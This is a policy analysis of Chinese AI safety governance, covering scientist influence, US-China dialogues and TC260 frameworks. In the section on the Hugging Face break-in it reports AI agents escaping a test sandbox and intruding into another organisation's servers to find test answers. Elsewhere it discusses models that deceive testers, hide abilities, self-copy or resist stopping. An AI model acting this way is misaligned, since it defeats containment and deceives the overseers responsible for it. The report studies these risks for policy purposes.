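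The record partly supports the claim that Chinese AI guidance documents lead to formal standards or rules. TC260's content requirements of February 2024 became a national standard in 14 months. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025, a year after Framework 1.0 came out, but the CAC had already drafted them when the framework was released, so they are weak evidence that frameworks lead to rules.

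Warnings about loss of control have progressed more slowly than content standards. Xi had used the committee's phrase about human control in speeches by 2023. But five years after the committee wrote it, and more than two years after Framework 1.0 came out, no regulator has turned the phrase into a test that a model can fail. Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. If so, the quick progress of content standards is weak evidence of how quickly officials will act on a risk that matters less to them.

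AI agents are the most likely exception. Companies want agents that stop when told to, customers will complain about those that don't, and TC260 has already included a long appendix on managing agents' risks in version 3.0. So a standard for interrupting agents seems fairly likely within a year or two. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to get, because it would restrict something Chinese companies are racing to achieve.

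### How much influence does this show?

| Test | Finding |
|---|---|
| Did the experts' view come first? | Yes within China: Gao and Huang's paper came three years before the first official scenario. Foreign warnings were older still |
| Is there a traceable route? | Yes for wording, from Xue's committee and TC260 into Xi's speeches. No visible route from Yao's or Zeng's warnings to Xi |
| Was the content distinctive? | Partly: the phrase on human control and perhaps self-awareness. Most of the rest is international |
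| Did the state accept a cost? | No known case |

Chinese scientists probably helped put loss of control on the policy agenda. They raised it early, several held official posts, and TC260's drafters worked with research institutes that take it seriously. ChatGPT and foreign warnings could have had much of the same effect, so it is hard to say how much later the subject would have come up without the scientists.

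The evidence that warnings have influenced policy is strongest for the wording of documents. Xue's committee wrote a phrase that China's leader was still using five years later, which few expert groups anywhere have achieved. But the committee was part of the state, and its wording was general enough for officials to adopt without accepting Zeng's view that AI could wipe out humanity.

Experts have had little visible effect on the design of rules so far. The agent guidelines reflect the right general idea, that people must be able to interrupt an AI system, but engineers in any country would recommend that. The guidelines do not appear to contain a test or numerical limit that anyone could trace to a particular Chinese scientist.

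There is no public sign that warnings about loss of control have influenced enforcement, though officials may have privately warned a company or held up a model without either side disclosing it. The warnings' influence on spending is hard to judge. The state pays for Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety testing, but it founded the laboratory mainly to advance Chinese AI.

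## Do talks between Chinese and foreign scientists move Beijing?

Chinese and foreign scientists have met regularly since 2023 to discuss how people might lose control of AI. The Chinese and American governments have also talked about AI in that time, though less regularly. The scientists have produced detailed proposals, but very little of the detail has made it into any agreement between the two governments. The scientists' meetings may have had more effect inside China, where some of the participants advise the state.

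### How contact might influence policy

In a Track 2 dialogue, experts from different countries discuss policy without officially representing their governments. Participants cannot make binding commitments, so the organisers have to hope they will persuade people at home.

Suppose a Tsinghua professor attends a closed meeting where an American researcher describes a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. The professor returns with an argument that few Chinese officials have heard. If the professor has also signed a statement with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, officials who cannot judge the research may take the argument more seriously. The professor also knows what worries American laboratories, and a leader's staff might well pass on a confidential report about those worries even though they would ignore another general warning.

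This mechanism is plausible but has weak points. Andrew Yao has a Turing Award and hardly needs added prestige from foreign scientists. Much of the evidence is public, so Chinese officials can read about misbehaving models without sending anyone abroad. The most valuable step is probably when scientists report back to officials, which outsiders rarely see. In a rare account of this step, Hu Side recalled reporting to Zhu Guangya every night during the 1988 nuclear talks, but nobody has published anything similar about AI.

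### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series of these talks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum, a Western non-profit, runs with Chinese partners. As of March 2026, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* listed four meetings.

The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the participants. They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They published their statement on 31 October, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park. Diplomats had already negotiated the declaration for that meeting, so the statement came too late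 to have much effect on it.

The Beijing Academy of AI helped host the second meeting, in March 2024, where Hinton and Xue Lan joined the group. The scientists agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. According to the organisers, the scientists then presented these to senior Chinese officials and company heads. This account is the clearest public record of the dialogues reaching Chinese officials, but it doesn't include the officials' names or responses.

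In Venice that September, participants called AI safety a "global public good". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out proposals from that period. Under one, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, so regulators would not have to prove it was dangerous. An international body would coordinate the national authorities, and countries could refuse market access to developers that broke global standards. Refusing market access resembles the trade rules that helped bring China into the ozone treaty.

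Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Participants warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to evade their developers' control, and they asked for red lines that countries could verify. The next day, the Chinese government published an action plan on global AI governance. Officials must have written most of it before the scientists finished their statement, so any similarity between the two is poor evidence of influence.

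### Concordia AI and other go-betweens

Foreign scientists cannot easily find the right people in Beijing on their own. Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded there in 2020, explains Chinese policy to foreigners and foreign research to Chinese readers, and runs safety forums at major Chinese conferences. The framework it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025 may matter more. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should not proceed. The framework is voluntary, but Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, could use his post at TC260 to propose the same thresholds as a national standard.

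AI Safety Connect works more publicly. It brings together policymakers, companies and academics twice a year, at AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Its co-founder, Nicolas Miailhe, spoke at a forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing, in October 2026. In an interview republished on the *China Youth Daily* website, he urged China and the United States to agree on limits to guard against loss of control, and said he wanted to slow the race without stopping it (张, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ["Miailhe: what should we do if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity?"]).

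A Chinese state outlet published a call for slower AI development by a foreigner, Miailhe, only weeks after the foreign ministry had dismissed one by Dario Amodei. Miailhe asked both countries to accept the limits and praised TC260's latest framework, both of which presumably helped him get published.

Scott Singer, who co-wrote some of the most detailed studies of Chinese AI safety policy, also convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to the author note for Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This gives him access few outsiders have, but also a reason to hope that dialogue works. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua began an older series in 2019, which has focused on military AI.

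### What the governments agreed

| Date | Meeting | Reported result | Does China's account agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Yes, China joined it |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Yes |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | New talks on AI safety | Not mentioned in the readout |
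| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Yes, with small differences |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Not mentioned in the readout |

At Bletchley, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. For the latest edition, 29 countries and three international bodies each nominated a member of the advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Zeng Yi represented China on the panel for the 2024 interim edition. A scientist can do more on the panel than by signing a letter, although it only advises on the report.

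The Geneva talks lasted one day. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was more specific, but it probably didn't come from scientists' dialogues. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. The Brookings and Tsinghua talks may have made the idea familiar in Beijing. China gave up little by agreeing, since it had shown no sign of wanting a machine to make that decision.

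*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at the May 2026 Beijing summit to hold new talks on AI safety. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned technology issues. The leaders may have agreed in principle and left officials to work out the rest.

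The record is much better for September. On the 24th, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also", quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House the same day, Xi called for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The White House announced a deal on the 25th, and China's State Council confirmed it a day later.

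ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and State Council texts, which are almost identical. Under both, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in" November.

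Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including today's chatbots, so the American name is not evidence that either government has accepted scientists' warnings about systems that surpass humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

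The incident channel is the most concrete part of the deal, but the White House did not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). If a Chinese company's AI agent copied itself to a server in Singapore, the company might not tell Beijing, and the published text would not clearly require Beijing to tell Washington.

### Has the dialogue met?

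The new US-China AI dialogue probably met once before the leaders announced it. Chinese and American officials discussed AI on 20 September during economic talks in New York, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms from the Chinese side. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they had already held one in Geneva. Both governments then promised a "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York talks as the first round.

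By 5 December, neither government appears to have announced the November round. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech that month that the dialogue existed and the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials may have met without saying so publicly, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange they had promised.

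Some reports of that conversation were optimistic. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety limits. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told an American television channel that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that used AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But later in the same interview, Bessent described a narrower promise, that no "major military operation" would start without a human.

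China's official account of the meeting mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge. It reports that Xi asked the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Even if Xi did make the pledge, it might not mean much. A human would still be involved if an officer had to approve 400 targets in a day, with less than four minutes for each. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

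### Did the scientists' proposals get through?

Chinese experts' wording has now reached summit diplomacy, in the phrase about human control. But Xue's committee wrote that phrase in 2021, two years before the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, so it did not come from the dialogues.

The Beijing red lines are a better test. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework six months after the meeting that produced them, and each red line has a counterpart in at least one version of the framework.

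| What AI should never do, according to the Beijing statement | Nearest match in TC260's frameworks |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without human approval | Self-copying (2024); "recursive" self-improvement (2026) |
| Unduly increase its own power | Seeking power (2024) |
| Substantially help people to make weapons of mass destruction | Misuse of nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge (2024) |
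| Carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | A model that broke into real systems (2026) |
| Deceive its developers or regulators about these dangers | Deceiving testers and hiding abilities (2026) |

The scientists spoke first, and their views could plausibly have reached TC260 through the officials they briefed and members who also advise the state. But the match could easily have another explanation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had described much the same dangers a year earlier, and the last two matches come from later incidents and experiments. TC260 also listed as risks to manage what the scientists wanted to prohibit. The dialogues may well have helped put these dangers on the list, but nobody can yet show that TC260 would have left them off otherwise.

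The evidence is weaker for the agreements with the United States. The incident channel resembles the Venice scientists' call for incident reporting, which came two years earlier. But governments have used crisis hotlines since the Cold War, and according to Stan, the United States proposed an alert system in the talks before the summit. If scientists did inspire the channel, they are at least as likely to have persuaded American officials as Chinese ones. The published text of the September deal includes none of the dialogues' more distinctive ideas, such as registering powerful models or making developers demonstrate safety. Neither government is known to have given anything up, since neither has to delay a model or let anyone inspect it.

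### Can foreign contact backfire?

Chinese officials may find a warning easier to dismiss if foreigners have signed it. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, so an official in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether an American who proposes limits on powerful models is worried about safety or about losing the AI race. American supporters of dialogue sometimes add to this suspicion. Chow describes former US officials arguing that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win over sceptics in Congress, but it gives China's security services a reason to stop Chinese scientists from attending.

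Chinese scientists who worry about this can repeat the warning in official language without mentioning the foreign meeting. That might make them more persuasive, but it would also make the meeting's influence almost impossible to trace.

The dialogues also tend to attract people who already agree. Yao signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the American research group FAR.AI, and he took part again in Shanghai. Suppose 30 of China's 200 most senior AI scientists fear losing control of AI, and 12 of those 30 attend a meeting. The meeting would look unanimous even though 85% of the senior scientists did not share the fear, so an official who knew the field would learn little from it. Better evidence that the talks change advice would be a sceptic who attended, changed their mind and then advised differently at home, but no such case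 seems to be public.

The organisers have reasonable answers to some of these objections. They hold meetings in China with Chinese co-hosts, and their statements ask every country to accept the same limits. Miailhe told his Chinese interviewer that a country has little reason to slow down if another refuses to be bound. He suggested starting small, with incident response for example, much as France and Germany started with coal and steel after the Second World War. On this view, the dull wording of the September deal matters less, because officials who learn to handle minor incidents together may trust each other with bigger ones.

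Selection is also less damaging if the talks aim to produce proposals rather than change minds. People who already share a fear can work out what they want governments to do about it and have a text ready when leaders become interested. By September 2026 leaders were interested, and the Beijing red lines had been available for two and a half years. The governments agreed to talk about risks and report incidents, but did not publicly adopt any red lines.

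## What besides scientists' views drives Chinese AI safety policy?

Chinese officials could have written most of their AI safety policy without listening to scientists such as Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi. They also want to protect the Party's rule, spread AI through the economy and keep up with the United States, and alarming incidents sometimes push them to act. Each of these influences would lead us to expect different rules. September 2026 is useful for comparing them because Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development that month, while one of its own committees warned in detail about loss of control.

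### Protecting the Party

If political security is the main motive, China's strictest AI rules would deal with threats to the Party's rule, and officials would worry about losing control of AI mainly when that would weaken their hold on information and public order.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out this thinking on 13 September in a magazine that the CAC publishes. The table lists Chen's six risk categories in their original order, with examples from a reprint on the financial site JRJ (2026).

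| Risk | What Chen describes |
|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Cyberattacks | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber that speed up the search for software flaws |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mining Chinese data, and Chinese users putting sensitive material into foreign AI products |
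| Unequal development | Countries using blacklists, technology controls and closed systems to hold others back |
| Social governance | Biased algorithms, poisoned data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible |
| War | Algorithms that identify targets and assist commanders, as in the US-Israeli war with Iran |

None of the six categories is AI escaping human control. Chen's remedies mostly strengthen the state. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), they include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early, faster work on AI laws, and more research on chips and software. A rise in Chinese spending on AI *anquan* could therefore include money for chip factories.

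Chen runs an intelligence service, which partly explains a list full of foreign enemies. China's binding rules are better evidence for the political explanation. Regulators set a pass mark for AI models on refusing forbidden questions, but apparently not on obeying an order to stop. Even official explanations of Xi Jinping's phrase about human control focus on ordinary harms. Two days after Xi's July speech, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control") gave algorithmic bias, information bubbles and misuse of personal data as examples of the dangers.

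The political explanation doesn't easily explain the technical detail in TC260's latest safety framework. A censor has little reason to write about AI speeding up its own development, though one might well care about models that deceive their testers, since they could also hide forbidden content. The Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision also fits this explanation poorly, since it came in a passage on public safety. In an interview that China Media Project published soon afterwards, a speaker said that leaders had come to see AI governance as an issue of national power, and no longer mainly as managing public opinion, a job they could leave to the CAC.

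### Growth and adoption

A government that cares most about growth is likely to accept safety measures that make people more willing to use AI and resist those that delay products. It is also likely to be more precise about AI adoption than about AI's dangers.

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 covers six areas, from scientific research to public services. Its main target is for new smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. As a rough baseline, Chen's essay reports that more than 500 million people in China, just over a third of the population, had used AI products by June 2026, although the target concerns devices and agents rather than people. No Chinese plan sets a comparable number or deadline for reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

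Many officials gain from AI adoption. The NDRC, the state's economic planner, and the industry ministry are central to carrying out the plan, and local officials want computing centres and successful AI projects to show their superiors. Even the CAC shares the goal, and its chief engineer, Wu Dong, promised in November 2025 that China would keep prioritising AI development through 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

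The law has a similar balance. Zou Xuegeng (邹学庚, 2026), a legal scholar in Beijing, quotes the clause on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law. The clause lists research, training data and computing power first, then ethics and risk monitoring, and finally the promotion of AI's use. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in 100 billion yuan a year. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court said that AI companies are generally liable for harm only if they were at fault, which also helps developers.

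China imposes costly AI rules when the subject is political, which is the main problem for the explanation that it puts growth above everything else. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) argues that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking content rules than about any future danger from their models, because a violation could threaten their business.

Adoption also gives the growth ministries a reason to want some kinds of safety. If an AI agent fails to stop when ordered in one of every 100,000 tasks, 10 million tasks a day would produce 100 failures, which a company's support staff could perhaps handle. A billion tasks a day would produce 10,000 failures, and some would probably involve payments, vehicles or hospital records. The state research institute CAICT similarly argues in its 2026 blue book on AI safety governance that the "flywheel" of AI development needs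 safety at its core to keep turning.

### Rivalry with the United States

If rivalry with the United States matters most, we would expect China to refuse any limit that would preserve an American lead, invest in its own technology, and use safety diplomacy to win support from other countries. It might still accept a limit after catching up, much as it signed the nuclear test ban once its laboratories had nearly finished testing.

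Two of Chen's six risks are directly about rivalry. One is that unnamed countries, clearly led by the United States, invoke "national security" to keep advanced technology from others. The other is military, since Chen thinks whoever has the better algorithms for finding and striking targets will hold the initiative in war. In a passage that Cowhig translates, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". The Chinese armed forces made "intelligentised" warfare a formal objective in 2019, and Lee finds little in their public doctrine to suggest they would support restraint.

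Chip controls give China a reason to distrust American safety proposals in particular. In July, Xi asked countries to oppose stretching national security to cover AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Beijing sees the chip controls as doing both.

Rivalry with the United States explains China's foreign policy on AI much better than its domestic rules. It doesn't explain why regulators make developers test for one danger and not another. It is also hard to disprove as an explanation, because it can support opposite policies. Fear of American AI models that can hack could lead China to build its own as fast as possible, or to demand that both countries restrict them.

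### The Hugging Face break-in

A shock can change policy quickly by showing officials a danger they had only read about. If shocks drive China's AI safety policy, new measures should come soon after incidents and address the kind of failure that occurred.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July, a week after Xi's speech, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) asked in the title of a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control. Zhong gives a fairly accurate account of the incident. OpenAI researchers had relaxed two models' safety restrictions to test how well they could exploit software flaws, but had denied them direct internet access. The models escaped through a flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compares them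 to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

Zhong also argues that an AI system may cause harm even if every sentence it produces is safe, because an agent can combine thousands of harmless steps into something its designers never imagined. China's compulsory tests for chatbots assess their answers. An official who accepted Zhong's argument would also want to test what agents do.

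But Zhong's conclusions are familiar. The commentary blames the break-in on America's market-led approach to AI, criticises the European Union for regulating too strictly, and rejects any halt to AI development. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, but no Chinese scientist, perhaps only because famous foreigners are more useful in an article about an American failure. Hinton gave his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI gets completely out of control at a conference in Shanghai, so Chinese hosts helped to give it an audience.

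Official concern about loss of control began before the break-in. Xi gave the July speech before OpenAI disclosed what its models had done, and TC260's first warnings were already two years old. Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, had also used the prospect of an AI "Chernobyl" to argue for safety thresholds and worst-case planning. The break-in may still have made TC260 more confident when it drafted its September framework.

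### September as a test

The American alarm began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post had 172 million views within days (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. Chen's essay appeared the next day. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying a Bloomberg report, found no sign of coordinated timing.

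Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal almost immediately. Besides the foreign ministry's charge of "fearmongering", Chinese state media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that rejection alongside Chen's warnings about political, economic and social stability. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

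The new framework, which warns about models that deceive testers and improve themselves, seems to contradict this response. Its drafters were probably not replying to Amodei, because the Chinese news report on the framework that Lee cites is dated 1 September, eleven days before Amodei's essay. Two parts of the state were doing different jobs, and both positions could suit the leadership.

| Explanation | Why name loss of control? | Why reject the American idea? | Fit |
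|---|---|---|---|
| Political security | It justifies more state supervision of AI | Foreigners would help decide how China develops AI | Fair on both |
| Growth | Naming a risk costs almost nothing | Slower development could cost a lot | Good, but silent on why drafters chose this risk |
| Rivalry | It helps China to claim leadership on global rules | The proposal came with plans to hold China back | Very good on the rejection, weaker on the framework |
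| Shock | OpenAI's agents had just escaped a test | No clear reason; a shock should make slowing down more attractive | Good on the framework, poor on the rejection |
| Scientists' advice | Scientists had warned of it for years | Leaders overruled them, or the scientists disagreed | Good on the framework, unclear on the rejection |

Economic growth and international rivalry together are the simplest explanation for both facts. A government with both motives would record a danger that might need managing later but refuse to slow down now, so the framework is weak evidence that the government is willing to give anything up for safety.

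The rejection of Amodei's proposal is also weaker evidence than many Americans assume. Thompson often hears the argument that America can't slow down because China won't (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). Amodei's proposal was not a fair test of that claim, because it combined a slowdown with measures against China. Even a Chinese government terrified of superintelligence might have rejected that package. A proposal with equal limits and no new chip controls would be a much better test, but Washington seems unlikely to make one soon.

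### What the scientists said

Sheehan and Zhuang found private interest in a slowdown among China's policy advisers. In public, however, Gao Wen, a leading scientist who sits on the state's strategic advisory committee on AI, has sided with the government. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and objected to restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao thinks regulators should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy.

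Gao also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of self-improving AI. Someone can consistently want both safeguards and fast development. But Gao's current position matters if he is cited as evidence that China's leaders listen to safety-minded scientists. If leaders did ask him about Amodei's proposal, he may well have told them to reject it.

Gao spoke nearly three months after the foreign ministry did, so his remarks are weaker evidence of his private views than the 2021 paper. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) attributes the quiet in that debate to "control, not consent". Scientists who disagreed with Gao had good reason to stay silent or to call for safeguards without mentioning speed. Fang Binxing did the latter in November, when he called for four prohibitions for AI agents.

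Company scientists sound even more eager to continue. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post's author has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, many of them would see a slowdown as a large sacrifice to avoid something that may never exist.

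### Is the debate about control or safety?

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on technological competition, argues that observers misread the events of September by assuming that both countries are having the same debate. Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast models should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure them. Lee thinks the main argument in China is between control and speed. The Party wants AI to spread quickly but fears losing control of information, data and social order as it spreads.

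On this account, the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China favour control, while the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry favour faster development. Scientists worried about frontier AI form a third, much weaker group around the science ministry, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the universities. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control".

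Lee's account fits the binding rules and Chen's essay very well. It fits the framework less well, because the CAC, which censors chatbots, also oversees the committee that wrote the framework's warnings about models that resist shutdown. Lee acknowledges that the camps blur but understates how much this matters, because a scientist who wants tests for dangerous AI doesn't need to defeat the control camp and may do better to join it.

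Some officials may also be calm about loss of control because they believe the state could stop it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. That could work against a model running in one Chinese data centre, but the Hugging Face agents had got into another organisation's computers before anyone stopped them.

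### Scientists as suppliers

Another reading gives scientists a larger role, even if they aren't the cause of official concern. Security agencies may decide for their own reasons that AI needs more supervision, but they would still need help carrying it out. Chen wants a platform that gives early warning of AI risks, and intelligence officers are unlikely to choose the warning signs, set the thresholds and build the tests all by themselves.

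Scientists already offer this kind of content. In June Zhao Chunjiang (赵春江, 2026), an engineering academician on the same advisory committee as Gao, told an internet security conference in Beijing that AI needed five layers of technical defence. CnAISDA's members could also supply tests. Song Jian set a close precedent when he helped decide how strict the one-child policy would be.

The evidence for this reading is thin so far. Nobody has published a list of who advises Chen's ministry, and the advisers could be security companies or the ministry's own engineers. The agencies would also choose what to buy. Suppose the platform started with 20 warning signs, 18 about rumours, deepfakes and data leaks, and two about models that deceive testers. Scientists could fairly claim to have got their subject onto the list, but the staff would spend most of their time on politics.

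### Where the motives meet

The four motives can operate together, and they support the same choice on some policies but not on others. The table is a rough judgement of how each motive would affect four possible measures.

| Measure | Political security | Growth | Rivalry | After a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering political content | Strongly for | Mildly against | Little effect | Little effect |
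| A standard for stopping AI agents | For | For, if it is cheap | Little effect | Strongly for |
| Testing models' hacking abilities | For | Little effect | For | Strongly for |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Unclear | Strongly against | Strongly against, unless rivals accept them too | For, perhaps briefly |

Scientists have the best chance with the two measures in the middle. Officials who care about hostile hackers, reliable products or American models could all support these measures, and they would need technical help to write the rules. Tests of hacking ability look particularly promising. A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous whether a foreign spy directs it or it acts without instructions, so Chen and Zeng could want the same test for different reasons.

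Such an alliance would make the scientists' influence harder to see. If China adopted a hacking test next year, that would be weak evidence of their influence, because the Ministry of State Security would have wanted the test anyway. Only unusual details in the test could show who had designed it. Economic growth and rivalry with the United States both give China reasons not to limit AI self-improvement, so if it adopted a limit without a matching American promise, scientists' advice would be a much more likely explanation than it would be for the hacking test.

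Companies may also come to support safety measures. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. On the same day, 1 December, the *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026) carried an essay calling safety and control an increasingly important precondition for AI's high-quality development. If foreign customers or Chinese banks began to demand proof that an AI agent will stop when told to, the industry ministry might support tests it would otherwise resist.

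A serious accident involving a Chinese model could affect Chinese safety policy more than the Hugging Face break-in did. Zhong could blame that incident on American policy because the models, the company and the victim were all American. If a Chinese company's agents escaped a test and shut down a Chinese hospital network, officials would have nobody else to blame and would need to announce a remedy quickly. They would probably choose one that already existed, such as a Shanghai AI Laboratory test or one of Fang's prohibitions. But they might equally censor the news, since that is the response they know best.
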